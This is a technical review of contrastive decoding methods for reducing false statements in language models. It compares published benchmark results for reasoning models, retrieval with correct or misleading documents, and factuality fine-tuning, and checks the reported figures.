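Reasoning models need methods that reduce false statements at least as much as ordinary models do. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with their non-reasoning counterparts on six benchmarks of long factual answers. Both reasoning models made more false statements on every benchmark, and their precision was more than 10 points lower on average. QwQ's precision was 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, though its answers contained more detail. DeepSeek-R1's answers contained less detail than its counterpart's.

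There is little evidence on whether contrastive decoding would make reasoning models more factual. Rashtchian and Juan, two of SLED's developers, report that SLED improved gpt-oss, which is the closest thing to a factual test. Other studies of contrastive methods in reasoning models measure accuracy in mathematics or the length of the reasoning.

Any method that acts on every token has more chances to do damage in a long chain of thought. If it turns a sound token into a damaging one once in 10,000 tokens, a 200-token answer has a 98% chance of containing no damaging token, but a 10,000-token chain has only a 37% chance. The true damage would be smaller, because reasoning models often catch their own mistakes and a longer chain also gives the method more chances to correct something. Contrastive decoding would also have to act in the middle of the reasoning, when the fact first comes up.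 By the time the model writes its final answer, it has usually stated the fact already and copies it with near certainty, which leaves the contrast nothing to change.

Reasoning models also usually run with sampling instead of greedy decoding. The recommended settings for Qwen3 are a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. The plausibility constraint can raise accuracy on its own when a model samples, so a test on these models needs a control for it.

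*Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies a contrast only at tokens where the model is unsure. It measures confidence as the average of −log P over the k most probable tokens. This average is higher when the model is confident, because little probability is left for the tokens after the first. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. When confidence falls into the lowest part of its recent range, the method makes a second prediction from a copy of the reasoning in which meaningless placeholders replace the most confident tokens. It then combines the two predictions with the same formula as context contrast.

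The tests covered four Qwen3 models, from 4B to 32B, and a 1.5B model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, using problems from four mathematics competitions. For the 4B to 14B models, accuracy was about 3 to 5 points higher than with ordinary sampling. It was about the same as with MTI, an earlier method that also intervenes selectively.

Some of this gain may come from making the model less random. If the damaged copy gave every token the same probability, subtracting it would have the same effect as dividing the temperature by 1 + α, where α is the strength of the contrast. At a temperature of 0.6 and an α of 0.5, the model would sample as if the temperature were 0.4. Tang and colleagues deliberately make the reference flatter than the main prediction, so their method may behave similarly. Comparing the method with simply lowering the temperature at the same tokens would show how much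 the reference adds.

*DoubtLess* (2026) contrasts Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B to shorten the larger model's reasoning. Across seven benchmarks, it removed more thinking tokens than the rival methods and left accuracy unchanged. Most of the removed tokens came after the model had first reached the correct answer. Accuracy did not rise as it had in the earlier tests on base models, although the small model was about 50 times smaller than the large one and so easily weak enough by the standard of those tests. That may be because the method targets reasoning length, or because a trained reasoning model has already learned most of what the contrast used to add.

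## Tests with documents in the prompt

Many assistants built on language models use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages related to the question, a program adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. This improves accuracy far more than any decoding method has. In tests by Gema and colleagues, one supporting document raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy on Natural Questions from 29.0% to 69.7%, and the 70B version's from 40.1% to 71.1%.

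A developer who already retrieves documents will care only about what contrastive decoding adds to retrieval. Shi and colleagues designed context contrast for prompts that include documents. Layer contrast is meant to draw out what a model learned in training, so it could make the model less likely to follow a document that contradicts what it learned.

### Context contrast on newer and larger models

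Shi and colleagues concluded that context contrast, which favours words the document makes more likely, gives more reliable output across models of various sizes, although their instruction-tuned models gained little. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023), a replication on news summaries and summaries written in response to a query, supported the result. Context contrast reduced factual errors and kept most of the word overlap with the reference summaries, but slowed decoding. The largest model in the study had 11 billion parameters.

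On the two Llama 3 Instruct models, Gema and colleagues found that the gain from context contrast depended on what the document contained. With a correct document, accuracy on Natural Questions rose by less than a point. When the document contained a planted answer, as in Shi and colleagues' test, the score rose from 60.6% to 74.2% at 8B and from 76.1% to 84.7% at 70B. News summaries also scored higher on an automatic check of factual consistency, going from 47.6 to 67.2 at 8B and from 61.3 to 65.6 at 70B, though they overlapped about a point less with the human summaries. These gains are fairly convincing because context contrast was a competitor to the group's own method.

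Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024) got much worse results in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*. They wrote their own version of context contrast because the original code was not yet available. They supplied the passage that comes with each question for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and the top result from a search system for PopQA. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent without a document, then with a document under greedy decoding, then with a document and context contrast.

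| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 14.8 / 57.8 / 47.6 | 40.5 / 79.4 / 66.1 | 14.0 / 31.2 / 26.3 |
| Falcon 40B | 28.6 / 53.3 / 49.4 | 71.7 / 72.1 / 20.7 | 28.8 / 39.2 / 35.3 |
| OPT 66B | 13.7 / 48.7 / 45.9 | 39.7 / 62.4 / 24.5 | 15.6 / 34.8 / 33.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.1 / 55.3 / 48.0 | 75.7 / 74.8 / 24.5 | 35.9 / 40.3 / 32.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.9 / 56.1 / 47.5 | 79.7 / 76.1 / 31.4 | 41.0 / 42.7 / 33.1 |

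Context contrast lowered all fifteen scores. The group chose the strength β = 0.5 by a search on validation data. The search presumably did not include β = 0, since that setting is ordinary decoding and would have scored best.

The sharp drop reported on TriviaQA is questionable. The paper lists the same score, 24.51%, for OPT 66B and LLaMA-65B, so one may be a copying error. Strict scoring probably also made the losses larger. Zhao and colleagues counted an answer only if it exactly matched a listed answer, whereas Gema and colleagues accepted any answer that contained one. If a method makes a model copy a few extra words from the passage, its score would fall a lot under the first rule but not at all under the second.

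Still, there is good reason to expect some loss on TriviaQA. LLaMA-65B and Llama 2 70B answered more questions correctly without the document than with it. When a model answers correctly without the document, subtracting that run penalises the right answer. In an invented example, the right name has a probability of 0.6 with the document and 0.9 without it, while another name in the passage has 0.2 and 0.01. At β = 0.5, the right name scores 0.6 × √(0.6/0.9), or 0.49, and the other name scores 0.2 × √(0.2/0.01), or 0.89, so the contrast picks the wrong name even though the passage and the model were both correct.

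Zhao and colleagues also planted wrong answers in the Natural Questions passages, the test that best suits context contrast. In their test, the method improved the score only for LLaMA-65B, from 59.3% to 60.4%. Scores fell by 4.5 points for FLAN-T5, 1.0 for Falcon and 4.4 for Llama 2 70B. The original study's large gains started from a much lower baseline, below 10% for LLaMA-30B. Zhao and colleagues told their models to answer from the context and showed them five examples, which probably provided much of the benefit expected from the contrast. The prompt cannot fully explain the difference, though, because Llama 3 8B Instruct also started at about 60% and still gained 14 points.

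The group's own method takes the model's prediction without a document and adds the difference between its predictions with the relevant passage and with an irrelevant one. It takes about three times as long as ordinary decoding. On Llama 2 70B it reached 58.9% on Natural Questions when the difference was added at a fixed strength, and 81.7% on TriviaQA when the strength changed at every token. No single version beat ordinary decoding on all three question sets for that model.

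### Correct, wrong and irrelevant documents

A search system sometimes returns a passage that is wrong, outdated or irrelevant, and a method that helps in one case may hurt in another. *CUB* (Context Utilisation Benchmark), by Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), is the widest comparison of methods across such cases. It covers eleven models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 at 1.5B, 7B and 32B, Cohere's Command A, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1. The seven techniques tested include fine-tuning, better prompts, and a setup in which copies of the model check the document and the answer.

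Two of the seven methods derive from context contrast. COIECD applies the contrast only when it detects signs that the document conflicts with the model's memory. ACD aims to protect the model from irrelevant passages by weighting the predictions with and without the document according to how uncertain each one is. The benchmark does not include the original method, reasoning models, prompts with several documents, or languages other than English.

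The questions come from three datasets. CounterFact consists of single invented sentences, 46 characters long on average, such as one that places a famous person's birth in the wrong country. Natural Questions uses real Wikipedia passages. To create conflicting documents, the group replaced the answer in the passage with a plausible wrong one. For irrelevant documents, they took the most closely related passage on the same page that did not contain the answer. DRUID pairs real claims from fact-checking sites with evidence from the web, and the model answers "True", "False" or "None".

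The main score is 1 or 0 for each question. With a correct or conflicting document, the model scores 1 if its first token is the one the document supports, even if the document is wrong. With an irrelevant document, it scores 1 if it gives the same answer as it did without a document, whether or not that answer is true. The score therefore measures how the model uses documents and doesn't directly measure whether its answers are true. The paper also lists ordinary accuracy.

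For techniques with adjustable settings, the group used 198 validation examples from each dataset, divided equally among the three kinds of document, and chose the values with the highest average score. For COIECD, this rule selected settings that made it ignore the document, because doing so earns a perfect score on irrelevant passages by definition. The group instead chose COIECD's settings for each model using correct Natural Questions documents, and used them everywhere. ACD needs no tuning.

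The table gives the Natural Questions scores in percent for ordinary decoding, COIECD and ACD, in that order. The group could not run COIECD or ACD on the three models it reached through an online interface, because the interface does not supply the logits.

| Model | Correct document | Document with a planted answer | Irrelevant document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 43.0 / 43.4 / 31.8 | 37.6 / 37.4 / 29.1 | 13.7 / 9.0 / 36.4 |
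| Pythia 6.9B | 52.7 / 53.9 / 43.8 | 43.9 / 43.8 / 36.1 | 16.2 / 10.2 / 32.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.0 / 42.4 / 46.7 | 41.1 / 39.2 / 42.8 | 22.4 / 45.8 / 39.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | 70.1 / 70.5 / 66.7 | 62.8 / 63.9 / 60.0 | 28.2 / 22.0 / 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7 / 71.7 / 72.3 | 65.6 / 65.6 / 59.9 | 25.3 / 25.3 / 41.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 76.2 / 76.2 / 76.3 | 65.0 / 60.1 / 62.1 | 31.0 / 40.8 / 44.6 |
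| Qwen 2.5 32B | 77.3 / 76.1 / 75.7 | 66.7 / 67.4 / 56.1 | 39.7 / 32.7 / 57.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 81.4 / 79.7 / 80.1 | 59.9 / 61.6 / 55.2 | 43.8 / 36.8 / 57.4 |

COIECD, which is meant to make models follow their documents, never gained more than 1.7 points on correct or conflicting documents. It also made five of the eight models more likely to change their answers because of an irrelevant passage. Its scores for Qwen 2.5 7B are the same as those for ordinary decoding in every column. This is probably a copying error, since the paper's worked examples for that model show the two methods giving different answers.

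As intended, ACD raised the score on irrelevant passages for every model, by 14 to 23 points, but it lowered the score by an average of 5 points on conflicting documents and 3 on correct ones. Averaged over the eight models, ACD raised the share of original answers kept on irrelevant passages by 17 points, but accuracy rose by only 3 points because many of the original answers were wrong. On documents with a planted answer, accuracy rose by 5 points because the models followed the document less.

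Model size and instruction tuning mattered more than either method. Under ordinary decoding, the base Qwen models followed a correct Natural Questions document 44% of the time at 1.5B and 77% at 32B. Instruction tuning added 26 points at 1.5B but only 4 or 5 at the larger sizes. Neither size nor tuning made the contrast clearly more useful. On conflicting documents, ACD's results worsened with size among the base models, from a gain of 1.7 points at 1.5B to a loss of 10.6 at 32B. Among the tuned models, ACD lost between 3 and 5 points at every size.

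The decoding methods had much larger effects on the synthetic sentences than on full passages. With the 32B base model, COIECD raised the share of planted CounterFact answers that the model repeated from 77.6% to 96.5%, while ACD cut it to 2.3%. On Natural Questions passages, COIECD raised the same model's share from 66.7% to 67.4%, and ACD lowered it to 56.1%. Larger tuned models also repeated planted answers less often from the short sentences than from full passages. The 32B Instruct model repeated 4.9% of the planted answers in CounterFact and 59.9% of those in Natural Questions.

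Hagström and colleagues trace part of this gap to the prompt. Their default CounterFact prompt had no instructions or examples, unlike the prompts for the other two datasets. The best of about a dozen alternative prompts raised every model to at least 93% on the planted answers, including GPT-4.1 mini, which started at 2.6%. On Natural Questions, better prompts added more than 2 points for only one of the eleven models. Hagström and colleagues ask whether some techniques help only when the original prompt was poor, which would also fit the difference between Shi and colleagues' results and Zhao and colleagues'.

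The more natural data have problems too. The passages in Natural Questions are real, but the conflicts in them are still artificial, and a check of 200 found 90% adequate. Most of the models switched to the correct answer after reading 244 (14%) of the "irrelevant" passages, so some of these may contain the answer. DRUID has only about 17 irrelevant test examples, too few for a reliable measurement. Most of its "conflicting" documents (84%) actually provide insufficient evidence, and the expected answer for these is "None".

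The two contrast methods gave inconsistent results on DRUID. When the evidence supported the right verdict, COIECD raised the 1.5B Instruct model's score by 17 points but lowered the 7B Instruct model's by 11, while ACD lowered the 1.5B Instruct model's score from 47.3% to 12.3%. COIECD's settings came from Natural Questions, so a poor match with DRUID may explain some of its variation. Averaged over all models and document types, the gain from each of the seven techniques was close to zero on both Natural Questions and DRUID.

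### When the document has the wrong date

One test passage in CUB gives 1967 as the year the Lupus Foundation of America began, but the benchmark's correct answer is 1977. The table below shows invented probabilities that a model might assign to the two years, with each year treated as a single token. The last column applies context contrast at β = 0.5.

| Year | With the document | Without the document | Ratio | Score |
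| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977, correct | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 1967, planted | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 1.13 |

Under greedy decoding, the model answers 1977 even though the document gives the wrong date, 1967. With the contrast, 1967 scores well above 1977, and it would score higher at any β above about 0.1. This change counts as an improvement on a test of context-faithfulness but as a new error on a test of factual accuracy. If the document were right and the model's memory out of date, the same arithmetic would correct a mistake, because the formula doesn't depend on which year is true.

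Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, makes the same point in a review of 116 works. (This is not the Huang who led the study of confident errors.) The review recommends testing on correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer. In its more everyday example, a user asks who runs an institution and the search system ranks a page about a former head first. Relying more on that page makes the answer worse, and an authoritative source that shows its date would help more than any decoding rule.

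Measured logits follow the same pattern as the invented ones. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, gave Llama-2-7B-chat the false statement that the official language of France is English, then asked for the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country, which is France. With the statement in the prompt, "French" had a logit of 17.58 and "English" 17.06, so the model kept its correct answer by a margin of 0.52. Without the statement, the logits were 19.27 and 12.21. Context contrast would make "English" more probable than "French" at any β above 0.08, and about 16 times as probable at β = 0.5.

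The same group built a variant of context contrast called DeCK, which first boosts tokens related to the supplied statement and then takes the log ratio. They tested it on MQuAKE, whose questions each require several facts, some of them altered in the prompt. Accuracy, meaning agreement with the altered facts, rose on all four chat models, from 85.4% to 91.3% on Llama 2 7B, from 63.8% to 84.6% on Llama 2 13B, from 31.6% to 54.7% on Llama 3 8B and from 34.1% to 46.7% on Mistral 7B. Context contrast can therefore make chat models much more likely to accept a statement that contradicts their memory, which is useful when the statement is a genuine update.

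### Layer contrast on Llama 2 chat models

The same researcher led a second study, *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), on the opposite risk. The team suspected that methods meant to bring out a model's own knowledge would make it trust that knowledge too much and overlook the prompt. They tested five methods on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2: DoLa, model contrast, and three that need additional training. Of those three, ICD contrasts the model with a copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned to hallucinate, while ITI and TruthX change the model's internal activations.

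They tested factuality first. The table's first three scores are for multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The last three are for FActScore's biographies and measure the share of requests the model answered, the number of statements per answer, and the share of those statements that sources support.

| Model | Method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | Answered | Statements | Supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
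| 7B | Ordinary | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 | 37.5 | 45.7 | 63.8 |
| 7B | DoLa | 32.9 | 60.8 | 29.5 | 40.7 | 48.7 | 61.3 |
| 7B | ICD | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.2 | 36.1 | 46.6 | 66.3 |
| 7B | ITI | 37.0 | 54.7 | 27.8 | 41.9 | 40.8 | 62.4 |
| 7B | TruthX | 54.2 | 73.9 | 44.3 | 40.6 | 43.7 | 65.3 |
| 13B | Ordinary | 37.7 | 55.6 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 37.6 | 52.5 |
| 13B | DoLa | 37.3 | 61.8 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 46.7 | 59.8 |
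| 13B | Model contrast | 28.2 | 54.9 | 29.8 | 74.2 | 39.8 | 53.5 |
| 13B | ICD | 45.6 | 67.5 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.4 | 59.5 |
| 13B | ITI | 38.9 | 53.4 | 29.6 | 78.9 | 34.5 | 55.3 |

DoLa raised MC2 by about 6 points on both models, but MC1 fell by 4.7 points on the 7B model and stayed about level on the 13B model. The group followed the evaluation settings of earlier studies. If those settings included DoLa's original TruthfulQA scoring without the softmax, part of the MC2 gain comes from length bias.

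On biographies, DoLa lowered the supported share from 63.8% to 61.3% at 7B and raised it from 52.5% to 59.8% at 13B. The 13B model also answered fewer requests with DoLa, 55.8% compared with 77.0%. If it declined mostly when asked about obscure people, the remaining biographies would be easier and the score would rise even if the model's knowledge had not improved.

Multiplying the last three columns gives a rough count of statements per request, including requests the model declined. At 13B, DoLa produced about as many supported statements as ordinary decoding (15.6 against 15.2) and fewer unsupported ones (10.5 against 13.8), but the statements covered fewer people. At 7B, DoLa raised supported statements from 10.9 to 12.2 and unsupported ones from 6.2 to 7.7, so the model mainly made more statements. The earlier comparison of fourteen decoding methods also found the 7B chat model's biographies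 less accurate with DoLa.

Model contrast used the 7B chat model as the weaker partner of the 13B one. It lowered MC1 by 9.5 points and raised the supported share of biographies by 1.0 point. The larger model is less than twice the size of the smaller one, and the method works better with a much wider gap.

Bi and colleagues sampled with every method, including the baseline, at a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.95 rather than using greedy decoding. The 13B biographies may therefore have benefited from the plausibility constraint alone, and the study has no control that separates the constraint's effect from the contrast's.

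### Edited facts in the prompt

For their main test, Bi and colleagues used MQuAKE and counted an answer as correct if it followed the altered facts in the prompt. One question asks for the official language of the country where the spouse of the creator of *WWE Velocity*, a wrestling show, is a citizen. The prompt states that Stan Lee created the show and that the official language of the US is German. Stan Lee's wife is a US citizen, so the expected answer is German. The prompt also contained 3, 5 or 10 worked examples, and in a fourth setting the model wrote out its steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

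| Model | Method | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples | 10 examples, with steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | Ordinary | 68.5 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| 7B | DoLa | 52.3 | 63.7 | 66.5 | 62.5 |
| 7B | ICD | 50.1 | 61.7 | 64.9 | 60.5 |
| 7B | ITI | 51.9 | 62.2 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| 7B | TruthX | 26.7 | 32.5 | 32.7 | 26.5 |
| 13B | Ordinary | 78.3 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| 13B | DoLa | 58.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
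| 13B | Model contrast | 55.2 | 62.6 | 67.1 | 64.9 |
| 13B | ICD | 59.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 67.6 |
| 13B | ITI | 64.3 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 65.7 |

Every method lowered accuracy in every setting, DoLa by 15 to 20 points and model contrast by 19 to 23. The paper reports some declines in percentage points and others relative to the baseline, so the accuracies are a safer guide than its headline figures.

The losses were larger with MeLLo, which splits a question into smaller ones and checks each provisional answer against a retrieved fact. DoLa lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 39.4% at 7B and from 63.8% to 35.6% at 13B, where model contrast scored 38.6%. MeLLo is closer to how a retrieval system works, because the model receives one relevant fact at a time and has to decide whether that fact contradicts its provisional answer.

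To find out why accuracy fell, the group collected 2,000 questions and compared the probabilities of the tokens that distinguish the altered answer from the model's original one. As they had predicted, each factuality method made the altered answer less probable on average and the original one more probable.

A preference for memory may not account for the whole loss. The group sorted the failures into answers that ignored the altered fact, answers that disputed it, and answers that did not follow the format of the examples. A decoding method that disturbs the output could cause the last kind without changing whether the model relies on its memory or the prompt. DoLa's usual repetition penalty could also add to the loss. If the penalty covers the prompt and the expected answer is a word in it, such as "German", the penalty lowers that word's score. Bi and colleagues took their layer settings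 from DoLa's published instructions but do not report whether they kept the penalty.

### Layer contrast with ordinary retrieval

These results do not establish that layer contrast harms a normal retrieval system, because the test rewards a model for accepting falsehoods. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt states that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *Hamlet* and asks which country its author is from. A model using one of the factuality methods answered that Shakespeare wrote it and was from England, which the test counts as an error. Most documents a search system returns agree with what the model learned in training or add to it, and few contradict it so flatly. However, a real update can look the same to the model as a falsehood. Another of the altered facts is that Toyota has a new chief executive, and a model that dismisses this false statement may well dismiss a true one of the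 same form.

The altered facts in MQuAKE are also single sentences with no supporting detail. CUB's results suggest that large tuned models are far more likely to ignore such sentences than full passages. A method that makes a model slightly less likely to use facts from the prompt could therefore lower accuracy much more on MQuAKE than on a test that supplies a Wikipedia paragraph.

Gema and colleagues tested this more directly on Llama 3. Their prompt contained one document with either the correct answer or a planted one. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the rows for news summaries, which give the factual consistency score.

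| Model | Test | Greedy | DoLa, lower layers | DoLa, upper layers | Model contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Correct document | 69.7 | 69.7 | 69.5 | – |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Planted answer | 60.6 | 60.8 | 61.0 | – |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | News summaries | 47.6 | 47.2 | 48.5 | – |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Correct document | 71.1 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Planted answer | 76.1 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 68.4 |
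| Llama 3 70B Instruct | News summaries | 61.3 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.7 |

DoLa never changed Llama 3's accuracy by more than 0.9 points, whether the document was correct or contained a planted answer. Layer contrast therefore does not always cause losses like the 15-point ones on Llama 2 when a document contradicts the model's memory. DoLa had also changed almost nothing when Llama 3 answered from memory, so it offers this model little benefit either. Model contrast lowered the 70B model's scores by 5 to 8 points on all three tests. The 8B model used for contrast can also read the document, so subtracting its prediction removes some of the information both models got from the document.

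The other direct test also used Llama 2. *LFD* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared DoLa with greedy decoding in a retrieval setup whose documents included the ones with the answer. (This is not the Sun who adapted DoLa to FLAN-T5.) On Llama-2-7B-chat, DoLa raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 57.5% to 58.1%, but lowered it from 29.0% to 25.5% on 2WikiMultihopQA, where a question needs facts from several documents. The loss is much smaller than on MQuAKE, but both datasets require the model to carry a fact from the prompt through several steps.

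Sun and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. They removed the answer from a document and measured how much the internal state of Llama 2 7B changed at each layer. The state barely changed in layers 1 to 14 and changed most in layers 15 to 26, which suggests that these middle layers take in the document. The change was smaller in the last six layers, and the group infers that these rely more on what the model learned in training. If so, DoLa can favour that learned knowledge by subtracting the log-probabilities of a layer that has just taken in the document from those of a final layer that relies less on the document. Their own method instead adds a middle layer's log-probabilities to the final layer's. The evidence comes mainly from one model, and the smaller change in the last layers could also mean that the model had finished using the document.

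SLED, the gentler method, might behave differently, but nobody appears to have published a test of it with retrieved documents.

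## Tests combined with factuality fine-tuning

Factuality fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it to prefer its own more accurate answers, whereas retrieval puts facts in the prompt. Contrastive decoding applied after fine-tuning has fewer errors left to correct, but the gains from the two methods could still add up if they correct different errors.

### How factuality fine-tuning works

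*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced a fine-tuning method that needs no human labels. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, such as ten short biographies of one person. Each answer gets a FActScore, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims, and a LLaMA-7B model trained for fact-checking judges them.

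In one of their examples, a biography calls the cellist Yo-Yo Ma a flutist who was born in Paris in 1951. The city is right, but the instrument and the year are wrong (he was born in 1955), so these three claims score 1/3. A second biography that got only the year wrong would score 2/3 and become the preferred answer of the pair. Ten biographies of one person give 45 such pairs, so 288 people give 12,960, minus any ties.

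The last step is direct preference optimisation, the form of preference training that Huang and colleagues modified to limit confident errors. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ(w · (G − B)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where G is the rise in the better answer's log-probability since training began, B is the same for the worse answer, and w is a fixed weight. At the start, G and B are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. With w at 0.1, if the better answer has gained 5 and the worse one has lost 5, the loss is 0.31.

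A second version of the recipe scores each claim by the model's own confidence instead of using Wikipedia. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 that a person was born in 1955 and 0.3 that it was 1953. If those probabilities match how often the model is right, a sampled claim about the year is correct 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. Training then favors answers whose claims score higher.

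This suggests why contrastive decoding might still help a tuned model. Training teaches a model which claims to make, so a tuned model might leave out the birth year and mention the cello. DoLa acts on single tokens, so it might correct 1953 to 1955 when the model does mention the year.

Training and testing use the same measure, so a model could learn to score well without becoming more accurate. To check, Tian and colleagues had people review 25 answers from each model. By their count, tuning raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. *FLAME* (2024) used the same method and also got more factual answers. But it found that training a model to imitate answers written with retrieved documents led to more false statements than ordinary fine-tuning did.

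### The first test of both together

Tian and colleagues published the final version of their paper in 2024, with larger test sets of 125 people and 100 medical conditions. They applied DoLa to LLaMA-7B and Llama 2 7B, both before and after factuality tuning. The "before" models had already been fine-tuned on the sampled answers, but not on preferences between them. Each table cell gives the result with ordinary decoding, then with DoLa. The counts are averages per answer, and the share is in percent.

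| Model and topic | Factuality tuning | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B, biographies | Before | 13.5 → 12.4 | 6.5 → 4.7 | 69.6 → 73.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, biographies | After | 14.5 → 14.8 | 3.7 → 3.3 | 81.2 → 83.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, medical | Before | 10.0 → 9.2 | 6.9 → 5.6 | 60.0 → 64.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, medical | After | 12.6 → 11.6 | 4.2 → 3.2 | 74.6 → 78.5 |
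| Llama 2 7B, biographies | Before | 13.5 → 13.3 | 6.5 → 6.5 | 68.7 → 68.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | After | 19.3 → 18.8 | 2.8 → 2.8 | 88.0 → 87.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, medical | Before | 10.7 → 9.9 | 6.2 → 6.1 | 62.7 → 62.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, medical | After | 13.3 → 13.1 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 80.9 → 83.0 |

Factuality tuning raised the share of correct facts by 12 to 19 points, while adding DoLa to the tuned models changed it by −0.7 to +3.9 points. Tuning also increased the number of correct facts in all four cases, by as much as 5.9 per answer, so the models did not become more accurate just by writing less.

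Applying DoLa to a tuned model usually made the answers shorter. It lowered the number of correct facts in three of the four cases. The exception was LLaMA-7B's biographies, which gained correct facts and lost incorrect ones. In LLaMA-7B's medical answers, DoLa removed about one correct fact for every incorrect one. This still raised the share of correct facts, because only a quarter of the statements had been wrong before.

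Tian and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which of two texts was more fluent. It chose DoLa's output over that of the model before factuality tuning in 16% of 100 comparisons. Against the same model, it chose the output of the version tuned with Wikipedia scores 33% of the time and that of the confidence-based versions 75% to 80% of the time. Tian and colleagues did not report fluency for DoLa combined with tuning.

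### Two readings of the same results

Tian and colleagues concluded that DoLa further raised the accuracy of models tuned with factuality preferences in most cases, except for Llama 2's biographies, but added that their test was not comprehensive. Later work cites their paper both for and against DoLa. A 2024 conference poster by Chuang and colleagues, who created DoLa, cites it as showing that DoLa is useful for such models. Da Silva and colleagues list it among several follow-up studies that found "little or no improvements" from applying DoLa to fine-tuned models. Both cite the 2023 version.

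The table supports Chuang and colleagues on the share of correct facts, but only for LLaMA-7B. In the 2023 version, DoLa raised the tuned LLaMA-7B's share by 5.2 points on biographies and 6.0 on medical questions, which is more than "little or no". But the average biography also had 2.4 fewer correct facts, along with 1.8 fewer incorrect ones.

Da Silva and colleagues are right about Llama 2. DoLa changed the tuned model's share by −3.0 and +1.1 points in the 2023 version and by −0.7 and +2.1 points in the final version. The difference between the two models matches Da Silva and colleagues' re-runs on multiple-choice tests. Whether DoLa works on a tuned model may depend more on the underlying model than on the tuning.

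The second study that Da Silva and colleagues cite is weaker evidence for their claim. *LISA* (2024) introduced a way to save memory during training by updating only a few randomly chosen layers at a time. It tested DoLa on Llama 2 7B after training the model on general instructions, not on factuality preferences. The paper compared the original model, with and without DoLa, to two trained versions with DoLa. It did not include a trained version with ordinary decoding, so the comparison cannot isolate what DoLa adds after training.

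DoLa was also tested on Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences that were not specifically about facts. In the final version of the paper by Tian and colleagues, DoLa raised the model's share of correct facts from 77.4% to 79.3% on biographies and from 61.9% to 62.4% on medical questions. Two other studies found that DoLa made the same model's biographies less accurate, so the small gain on biographies is doubtful.

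### An additivity check

If the gains from contrastive decoding and factuality fine-tuning are additive, the gain from using both should equal the sum of the separate gains. The table shows the change in the share of correct facts, in percentage points, relative to the model before factuality fine-tuning. It includes results from both versions of the paper.

| Version | Model and topic | DoLa alone | Tuning alone | Sum | Both together |
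| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | LLaMA-7B, biographies | +18.6 | +24.4 | +43.0 | +29.6 |
| 2023 | LLaMA-7B, medical | −5.4 | +7.7 | +2.3 | +13.7 |
| 2023 | Llama 2 7B, biographies | −0.5 | +19.4 | +18.9 | +16.4 |
| 2023 | Llama 2 7B, medical | +5.5 | +14.8 | +20.3 | +15.9 |
| 2024 | LLaMA-7B, biographies | +4.1 | +11.6 | +15.7 | +13.5 |
| 2024 | LLaMA-7B, medical | +4.0 | +14.6 | +18.6 | +18.5 |
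| 2024 | Llama 2 7B, biographies | −0.3 | +19.3 | +19.0 | +18.6 |
| 2024 | Llama 2 7B, medical | 0.0 | +18.2 | +18.2 | +20.3 |

In the final version, the combined gain is within 2.2 points of the sum of the separate gains in every row. DoLa added 2.0 points on average before tuning and 1.8 after it, so most of its small benefit remained. The Llama 2 rows provide little evidence about additivity, however, because DoLa alone produced no gain there.

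The 2023 rows are far less regular. The combined gain was 13 points below the sum of the separate gains on LLaMA-7B's biographies and 11 points above it on its medical answers. Small samples are the most likely reason. Nearly every average count in the 2023 version is a multiple of 1/32 (for instance, 474/32 rounds to 14.81), which suggests that each came from 32 answers. Much of DoLa's apparent benefit when used alone on biographies also came from a poor baseline, which scored 56.8% in 2023 and 69.6% in 2024.

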